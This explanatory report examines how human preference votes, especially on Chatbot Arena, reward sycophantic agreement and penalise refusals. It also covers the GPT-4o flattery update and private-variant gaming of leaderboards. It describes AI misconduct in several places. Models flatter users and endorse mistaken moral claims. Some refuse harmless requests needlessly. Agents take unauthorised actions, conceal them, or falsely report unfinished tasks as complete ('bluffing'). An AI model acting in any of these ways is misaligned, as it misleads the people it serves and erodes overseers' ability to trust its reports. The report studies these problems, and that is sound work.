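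Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language. On the arithmetic problems, all three styles made it harder for readers to tell right answers from wrong ones, and elsewhere the results were mixed. Two methods that added new information modestly improved readers' judgement. For mathematics, the researchers compared each explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text.

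A voting site could do the same and show a fact-check beside each answer. In the cake pan battle, a note giving the two areas might well have changed the vote. But voters would then partly be repeating the fact-checking model's conclusions, including its errors, and Arena's argument for asking people depends on them judging for themselves.

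## Do voters prefer to be agreed with?

A fact-check beside an answer may not help a voter who wants to hear something else. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler shows a model a letter and says it is ready to send. The model should agree if the letter gives the dates and asks for a repair. But if the letter accuses the landlord of fraud without evidence, agreeing would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts warrant correction or doubt.

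If a test counts every agreeable answer as sycophantic, voters who prefer deserved agreement will appear to prefer flattery. Several of the best-known results are open to this objection.

### Early evidence from paid raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people preferred replies that agreed with them, using HH, a dataset from their employer, Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then estimated each feature's effect on people's choices with a regression much like the one Arena later used for style control.

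Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the workers preferred. But truthfulness helped too, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% equals a lead of about 42 points on Arena's scale, close to what LMSYS estimated for the effect of a typical advantage in length.

To test whether people would choose flattery over truth, the team wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception with one that explained why it was wrong. Five workers judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the test measures how well people resist a convincing error,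 not how much they enjoy being told they are right.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 did worse, scoring the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This was partly because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that gave reasons usually scored higher than flattery, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time.

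Replies to requests for personal advice often can't be checked against facts. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a broader definition of sycophancy, based on what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain around others. They call a model socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, for example by offering sympathy without criticism, hedging its advice, or accepting the assumptions in a loaded question. Across eight models, 76% of replies to requests for advice offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human replies.

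The team also examined 1,404 requests for advice from preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more sympathy and hedging than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. This is better evidence that people like gentle wording than that they like being told what they want to hear, and gentle wording may be what a distressed person needs.

### When people talk to a flattering assistant

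Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who gets a flattering assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either the narrator or the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

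In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Yet the advice seems to have been bad for them. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

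The 9% is a difference between average ratings, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Each participant used only one kind of assistant, so the figure doesn't show how often people would choose the flattering one in a direct comparison.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to a vote. 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants in random order, for three turns each. One assistant supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that supported their views, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

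People who chose the agreeable assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. Many participants could apparently distinguish good company from good advice, and they were asked about company. Arena asks voters to choose the better answer, so the same person might choose differently there.

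These choices also conflict with what people say they want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain then made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, the "soft" version was supportive but could still raise concerns, the "hard" version agreed even against the facts, and the baseline had no special instructions.

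| Version | Correct answers after repeated pushback |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They gave the objective version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. The objective version also scored lowest for satisfaction. One reason may be that it unsettled people. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline.

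The discussion topics had no right answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately, so nobody in this study preferred a false answer to a true one. They also could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of a cooler tone. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on their emails, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

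Neither sycophantic version earned significantly higher ratings than the baseline, the ordinary model, although with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a small advantage. The ordinary model was already fairly agreeable. It sided with users on 72% to 80% of questions across three opinion tests, where a model with no tendency to agree would score 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise compared their sycophantic assistant with a neutral one whose replies had been through a second step to remove affirming language. **People may penalise an assistant for being less warm than they are used to more than they reward it for extra flattery.** If so, a developer could lose many votes by making an agreeable model blunt, and would gain few by making it more flattering.

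### Agreement that is deserved

None of these studies measured how much real votes favour unearned agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to measure this in October 2026, using about 41,800 examples from Arena, HH and Community Alignment in which the user made at least one claim.

The study's grader is an LLM judge, by default Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It first labels each claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then scores each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Combining the two shows whether a reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In one of the study's illustrations, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant plans to wreck his ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. The sycophantic reply ends by saying that the landlord made his choices. The good reply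 shares the tenant's anger but recommends a single honest review.

The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. On Arena these shares were 28.4% and 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 points. In the remaining 51.8% of comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable reply, leaving out equal pairs |
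|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the others and shows that HH's raters and Arena's voters favoured agreement equally. HH has the larger margin only because its replies differed in agreeableness more often. A model with a 59% win rate would gain about 63 points on Arena's scale, but only if it were the more agreeable one in every battle. The figures are also not adjusted for length or quality, so some of the advantage may come from other features of the agreeable replies.

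Much of the preference was for agreement that users deserved. The margins for some kinds of claim were:

| Claim | Arena | HH | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

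The bottom row is the exception, and it matters most for sycophancy. Of all the kinds of claim in the table, Arena's voters leaned most strongly towards the more agreeable reply when users were wrong about a moral question or their dealings with other people. The researchers report only that each group contains more than 100 comparisons. If this group had barely more than 100 and half its pairs were equal, the true margin on Arena could be from about 10 to 36 points. The true margin in Community Alignment, measured at −2.3, could easily be zero.

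Across all claims, wrongful agreement brought only a small advantage. When exactly one of two replies on Arena agreed where it should not have, that reply won about 55% of the time. When exactly one challenged a sound claim, it won only about 26% of the time. Voters therefore punished needless contradiction much more heavily than they rewarded undeserved agreement. A developer chasing votes would have a reason to make a model contradict people less often, unless the model were very good at recognising when people are wrong.

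### How far to trust the grader

Three of the study's authors labelled 299 replies and discussed their disagreements before finalising their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 replies (92%). In the other 24 cases, it flagged a reply as wrongly agreeable when the majority did not, so it probably overstates how common sycophancy is. It was also right on 92 of 99 further examples with agreed expert labels.

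Those checks concern a yes-or-no verdict on wrongful agreement. The margins depend on a finer judgement about which of two replies agrees more, and two other LLM judges matched the default grader on only 54% and 61% of pairs. The overall margins varied much less between judges, ranging from 8.6 to 10.2 points on Arena, 7.1 to 10.6 in HH and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Only these overall margins were compared across judges, so the +23.4 for invalid moral claims comes from a single grader.

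The study's authors worked at Meta, which trains language models on preference data and so benefits if such data is mostly harmless. The dataset that looks best, Community Alignment, is Meta's own, and some of the authors helped create it. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the team published its code and reported the awkward result for moral claims on Arena. But a replication by researchers without a stake in the answer would be useful, ideally with human graders for the moral claims.

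### The people or the protocol

Language explains little of the difference between Arena and Community Alignment. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only the English part of Community Alignment, its margin was still just 0.7 points.

Nationality does not explain the difference either. For valid factual claims, HH's mostly American workers had a margin of 14.5 points, while American raters in Community Alignment had a margin of 3.4 points. However, in 80% of those Community Alignment comparisons the two replies were equally agreeable, presumably in part because one model had written both. Where the replies differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, the same as on Arena. In this group at least, the margin was small because the replies were usually equally agreeable, not because the raters had unusual tastes.

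In Community Alignment overall, the more agreeable reply won only 52% of the unequal comparisons. When users made contested claims about themselves, American raters favoured the *less* agreeable reply by 14.2 points.

How people approach a conversation may matter more than where they live. Arena's users more often signalled that they wanted support rather than criticism. When such users made contested claims, the margin in favor of agreement on Arena was 18.8 points. When users were wrong but had invited criticism, the margin was −3.5, so voters who asked for honesty may have slightly preferred it.

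Arena's users also bring their own problems, whereas HH's workers wrote messages for pay. This fits how the margins changed with the potential harm of mistaken agreement. On Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, while in HH it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Anthropic's instruction to reward honesty may have contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Arena voters always judge answers to their own prompts, while conversations in Community Alignment begin with a preset prompt. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't support the conjecture, because people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher whether the conflict was imaginary or their own. The participants with an imaginary conflict had put themselves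 in the narrator's place, which may have been enough to produce the bias.

The protocol, including the choice of replies, seems to matter more than the raters' nationality. A proper test would have the same people judge the same replies under both sets of instructions, sometimes for their own prompts and sometimes for a stranger's.

Adding agreeableness to style control would be a poor remedy, because it would also penalize models for agreeing with users who are right. For training data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking which kinds of claim show the bias and giving those examples less weight.

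### From small biases to flattering models

A slight preference among raters can grow during training. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. In the simplest case a model can give only two replies to a mistaken user, one that agrees and one that corrects, and their formula becomes

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

where β measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high-scoring replies. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives it an advantage of about 0.2. A model that used to agree half the time will then agree 73% of the time when β is 5, and 88% when β is 10. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7% when β is 5, so one that is already sure of the facts has some protection.

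The formula shows what can happen, but most sycophancy may not come from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came in a stage after preference training, when OLMo 3's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

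That test counts any agreement with a stated opinion, deserved or not, and results from small open models may not apply to commercial ones. But the result weakens the argument that raters made the models agreeable because raters like agreement. Developers choose the example answers, so they would be partly responsible for the models' agreeableness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which a developer blamed user feedback for a model's sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

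OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It had also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

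The company had several chances to notice. The update did well on its standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs ratings, usage and choices in side-by-side comparisons, which suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behaviour, said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style.

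OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite a vague unease among its experts, and later called this "the wrong call". On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's hidden instructions because of the behaviour it had seen. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time. That may be right, but the preference for sycophancy does not seem to fade with time alone. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people talked to one assigned assistant in twelve sessions over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic assistant kept rating the conversations as more helpful than the others did, and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end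 they were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral assistant, an effect that conversation ratings don't measure.

Both accounts are OpenAI's own and contain no figures from the live test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back a model over behaviour problems even when live tests with users looked good.

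## Do preference votes penalise safe behaviour?

A model can also lose a vote by declining a request. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks for a letter that appears to come from a law firm. One model writes it and the other refuses. The tenant gets what they wanted from the first model, while the landlord, whom the letter would deceive, has no vote. Or suppose the tenant asks how to repair the gas burner themselves. One model gives instructions and the other says to call an engineer. The tenant votes within minutes, before anyone could know whether the repaired burner leaks.

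When a model complies with a harmful request, the voter gains, while the harm may fall on someone else or come later. Anthropic addressed this in the HH dataset by collecting judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness in separate tasks. Arena asks voters only which answer is better, so there is some reason to expect safe behaviour to lose votes, but refusals can also lose because they were unnecessary.

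### Refusals in 50,000 battles

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured how users vote on refusals, using the same 57,477 public Arena votes as the deletion studies. Pasch kept the 49,938 battles with one prompt and one reply from each model, because longer conversations may include attempts to get round a refusal. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a small language model to label the rest. It correctly labelled 88% of the answers held back for testing.

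The labels separate two reasons for refusing. In an ethical refusal, the stated reason is law, safety or propriety, or the response is only that the model can't help with such a request. In a technical refusal, the model lacks the information or ability to answer, as when someone asks for the current price of gold. A disclaimer is milder, since it is a reservation attached to an attempted answer.

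| Answer | Share of answers | Won | Tied | Lost | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 31% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worst and almost never beat an ordinary answer. They often tied, probably because both models refused the prompt. Voters penalised disclaimers much less. A developer who cared only about votes would have the model add a disclaimer and then comply.

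Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch makes no causal adjustment, so the gap could partly reflect which prompts draw refusals and which models refuse. Arena's format largely addresses this, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt. Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for the competing models and the length of their answers. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32.

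### What refusing does to a model's rank

The formula behind Arena's text ranking has no special rule for refusals. A refusal that loses a vote counts as an ordinary loss. If both models refuse and the voter clicks "both are bad", each gets half a win. Refusing therefore lowers a model's score mainly when its rival complies.

With ties counted as half a win, Pasch's regression implies that an ethical refusal lowers a model's expected score in that battle by about 35 percentage points. If two models are equally good but one refuses five more prompts in every hundred, the one that refuses more would win about 48.3% of battles between them and rate about 12 points lower. In November 2026, the top four models on the list were within 15 points of each other. Style control would probably recover little of this loss, because the regression already controlled for length. The estimate assumes that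 voters still react to refusals as they did with the models of 2023 and early 2024.

When a developer's model refuses requests, more permissive competitors benefit. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model the requests people make and the answers they prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. They estimate that a uniform refusal policy could remove this opportunity but leave the market more concentrated among proprietary developers.

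### Judges with no use for the answer

LLM judges favoured ethical refusals more often than human voters did. In Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judged the same battles as the voters. Ethical refusals won 31% of these battles with GPT-4o as the judge, 27% with Llama and 8% with the voters.

Those figures overstate the disagreement, because the judges rarely called a tie on anything. Voters declared a tie for 31% of ordinary answers, GPT-4o for 9% and Llama for 3%. GPT-4o in fact gave ethical refusals almost as many losses as the voters did (50% against 51%). It mostly turned ties into wins, perhaps by picking the better of two refusals where a person saw nothing to choose between. Counting each tie as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

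| Result with ties as half a win | Voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

The gap on ethical refusals shrinks from 23 points to 12 for GPT-4o and from 19 to 6 for Llama. Both judges were more lenient than the voters only on ethical refusals, and were slightly harsher on technical ones.

Pasch suspects that the judges approve of such refusals because their developers trained them to refuse in the same way. A simpler possibility is that a judge has no use for the forged letter, so it loses nothing when a model declines to write it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Pasch doesn't argue that either the voters or the judges are right. But replacing voters with LLM judges would change how a ranking treats caution, and a developer who trains on a judge's verdicts may get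 a model that refuses more than its users want.

### Did the refusals deserve to lose?

Many of the prompts that drew ethical refusals probably deserved an answer. Pasch ran all of them through OpenAI's moderation filter, a program that flags prompts about violence, hate, crime and similar subjects, and it left 70% unflagged. Some asked for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Someone who asks for a harmless joke and gets a lecture has good reason to vote for the model that told the joke, and a ranking that ignored such votes would hide a defect. Interconnects had made the same complaint about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's losses to GPT-4o-mini.

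If needless refusals were the whole explanation, refusals of flagged prompts should do about as well as other answers. They did better than the rest, but still badly:

| Prompt that drew the ethical refusal | Number | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 45% | 43% |
| Flagged as illicit | 443 | 15% | 51% | 34% |

Refusals lost more than twice as often as they won, even when the prompt was flagged as illicit. Some of voters' apparent tolerance for refusals on these prompts may also be due to the competing response. Both models are more likely to refuse a plainly dangerous prompt, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against a full answer. These win rates do not adjust for this.

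However, the filter is a crude guide to which refusals were justified. It flags requests by subject, so it could count a fight scene in a novel as violent but miss the forged letter to the landlord. A better test would have people with no stake in the answer decide which requests a model ought to refuse, without seeing the votes, and then check how refusals of those requests fared in the voting.

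Some evidence suggests that users give little weight to harmful intent when they judge a model's response. In the user study behind *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgements of what was ethically appropriate, while whether the user's intent was harmful accounted for 0.04%. If voters think similarly, they will seldom judge a refusal less harshly because the request was harmful.

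Developers can reduce the penalty without making the model comply. Among ethical refusals, Pasch found that an answer one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, a large gain when the average win rate is 8%. Staying closer to the prompt's subject added 1.6 points. The longer refusals may have done better because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. For example, a model that refuses to forge a lawyer's letter for a tenant can still tell them where to get free legal advice.

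### Admitting ignorance, and walking away

Technical refusals raise a related problem, since a model that admits it doesn't know may be safer than one that guesses. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such refusals. Each of 599 participants rated 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and some were false, and four of the five groups also saw refusals. Models wrote the correct and false answers to the same questions, so that the topic could not explain differences in their ratings.

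People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They still rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but made no difference when they were frequent. When a system sometimes refused, people did not rate its other answers as more accurate. This suggests that a model that guesses would please more voters than one that admits ignorance, even when voters doubt the guess. However, the researchers chose the questions and measured satisfaction rather than votes, and someone who needed the answer might be less forgiving of a false one.

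People's behaviour outside battles suggests that a refusal may matter less to them than the votes imply. A model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. Kireyev compared such cases in public chat logs to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user writes back. The logs covered 15 models, some in more than one collection, and gave 13 estimates precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimated drop was 0.2 points, and the confidence interval excluded drops larger than 0.7 points.

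A user who writes back may still be annoyed. In one estimate, refusals seemed to increase replies, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. These users saw only one answer, but an Arena voter sees the refusal beside another model's answer, which makes the refusal look less helpful. Votes may therefore exaggerate how much refusals put people off in ordinary use.

### When the model acts and the voter sees only the result

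Voters can see a refusal, but when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools, much of what matters for safety is hidden from them. Suppose the tenant asks an agent to email the landlord. The agent might send the email but also write to the landlord's employer, or the email might fail and the agent might report that it was sent. In both cases the tenant reads a positive summary and may well approve.

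*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept for a 2026 report on risks from advanced AI, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to conceal something. These cases don't establish how common such behaviour is, but they show why a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Arena's Alignment Index covers unauthorised actions, false claims that a task is finished, and statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, according to IT之家. It scores 27 models on more than 90,000 agent sessions. About one in eight sessions of 20 or more messages contained an unauthorised action. The rate is probably lower in shorter sessions, which give an agent fewer chances to overstep.

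To detect these failures, an evaluator has to compare what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. Arena's logs of agent sessions allow this comparison because they include the user's messages and corrections, the agent's tool calls, and any error messages. For example, an evaluator can use the log to catch an agent that says its program works when the last command ended in an error. Arena uses the term "bluffing" for one kind of false report, in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. Deciding whether an action was authorised is harder, because users rarely spell out everything an agent may do.

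**The Alignment Index does not measure preference.** Nobody chooses between two answers, and a session that pleased the user can still count as a failure. Arena also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in how they receive the index.

The order of models on the index seems to differ from their order by votes. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the index's preliminary list in October 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 had led the vote-based text ranking, and in late November models from Google and Meta held its first four places. But these lists date from different weeks and cover different sets of models. The text ranking also concerns conversation, where an agent's failures may never arise. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that votes don't reflect such failures. A better test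 would compare votes and failures in the same agent sessions.

### Measuring refusals without votes

On 3 December 2026, Arena published a separate safety ranking of agents, which does not use votes either. According to 凤凰网, Arena picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models each attempted every request five times, in an isolated environment with no internet access, and other models graded the results.

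On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Repeating requests helped the attacker, since M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of them. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently. Fraud succeeded more often than hacking, at 18.9% against 11.6%.

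Judging an agent by its final message can miss actions it took earlier. In 29.5% of cases, the agent eventually refused but had already taken some action, so a reader of the conversation alone would credit it with a refusal. Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. The ranking is a preview, with no live users to press the agents further, and does not yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

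An agent should refuse all 735 requests, so one that refused everything would come first. Votes have the opposite fault, since they favour a model that never refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December designed to avoid both faults. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals. Such an index can penalise both needless refusals and dangerous answers, but its designers have to decide beforehand which requests are harmful.

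## Can a developer raise its rank without building a better model?

Instead of guessing what voters will prefer, a developer can train several versions of a model, enter them all on Arena and see which one wins. A private variant is an unreleased version tested on Arena under a code name. Best-of-N selection means testing N versions and publishing only the one that scores highest. This is not vote rigging, since every vote may be honest. The published score can still mislead, because the chosen version may have been lucky in its votes or may suit Arena's voters better than it suits other people.

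### Twenty-seven versions before one release

Most of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared in April 2025 and later at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public records leave out private variants, so the team also used a program to enter about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and prompt the models for their identities. Arena discards votes when a response reveals the model's identity, so the program's 5,864 battles should not have affected the scores.

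Replies from many of the code-named models revealed who had developed them. For example, replies from "polus" and "kronus" identified them as Llama models trained by Meta. The team traced 27 private variants on the main text ranking to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for questions about images. Meta then made one model public, which entered the list in second place.

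A model's answers about its own identity are not fully reliable. Responses from some of Arena's own experimental systems identified them as ChatGPT, and the researchers assigned these systems to Arena only by recognising their names. They never got a usable answer from fourteen other models. The three months included Meta's preparations for releasing Llama 4, so Meta's count was probably higher than usual.

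The researchers suspect that developers were testing several versions of a model in parallel even earlier. In November 2024 Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st with another version. Building a new model takes much longer than a week, so Google had probably been testing more than one version at once.

Singh and colleagues call this testing undisclosed, but Arena disputes that. LMSYS (2024) had published rules for unreleased models more than a year earlier. Arena would privately give the developer the model's score and up to 20% of the votes, then remove the model. The rules did not specify how many versions a developer could test. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, any developer may enter as many as the site has capacity for, and large labs enter more because they build more. But the company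 promised to state this policy explicitly in future, which suggests that some developers had not known about it. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs.

The critics have their own interest in the rankings, because several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles, according to their account, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But some of those tests were experiments for the paper, and the comparison leaves out Meta and Google.

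### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer enters 50 identical copies of one model, collects 3,000 votes on each and publishes the highest score. The copies are equally strong, so any difference between their scores is luck. When a model meets opponents of about its own strength,

standard error of the score ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

which gives 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 such scores lies about 2.25 standard errors above the true value on average, so the published score would be about 14 points too high. With other numbers of copies and votes, the average gain from luck would be:

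| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's own estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points. Ties could account for most of the difference, because a tie moves a score less than a win or a loss does. If 31% of votes are ties, as they were for ordinary answers in Pasch's data, the standard error falls to 5.3 points and the gain falls to about 12.

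The role of luck is therefore mostly settled. An early version of the paper estimated that private testing could add more than 100 points to a model's score. LMArena objected that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves, not from measurements on the site. The objection is fair, but a gain of 11 to 14 points still matters at the top of the list, where the leading models are about that far apart.

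Votes cast after the choice erase this gain, because the winning copy was lucky only in the votes used to select it. The gain disappears at once if Arena discards the earlier votes. If Arena keeps them, another 3,000 votes cut the gain from 14 points to 7, and another 27,000 cut it to little more than 1. Arena is right that the bias fades, but it is largest when a model is new, and, as Constantin notes, developers routinely quote their Arena rank in launch announcements.

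In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference.

Both sides are right about this experiment. The 17-point gap is within its uncertainty of about ±30 points, since each score had an interval of roughly ±21. But the researchers' point holds even if the difference isn't significant, because a developer who can publish 1,069 and withhold 1,052 gains several places, and nobody who sees only the published score can tell.

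### Choosing the version that voters like

Real variants differ in ways that matter to voters. A developer can train the same underlying model to write at greater length, refuse less often or sound more cheerful, and voters will like some of the results better than others. Suppose the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. The best of 50, after 3,000 votes each, would then score about 47 points above the average variant. Only about 4 of those points would come from luck. The other 43 would remain however many new votes were cast, because voters prefer the chosen version.

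Nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. That 38-point gap is uncertain by about ±34 points, so the true difference could be anything from a few points to about 70.

Arena does not regard the lasting part of the gain as a bias. It believes any sizeable rise must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

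Whether releasing the variant that voters prefer gives users a better model depends on how the variants differ, which the score does not show. If one variant understands more requests than the others, voters will tend to choose it, and users of the released model benefit. If the variants are equally capable but one is more flattering, voters may choose that one, and the developer gains rank without making the model more useful.

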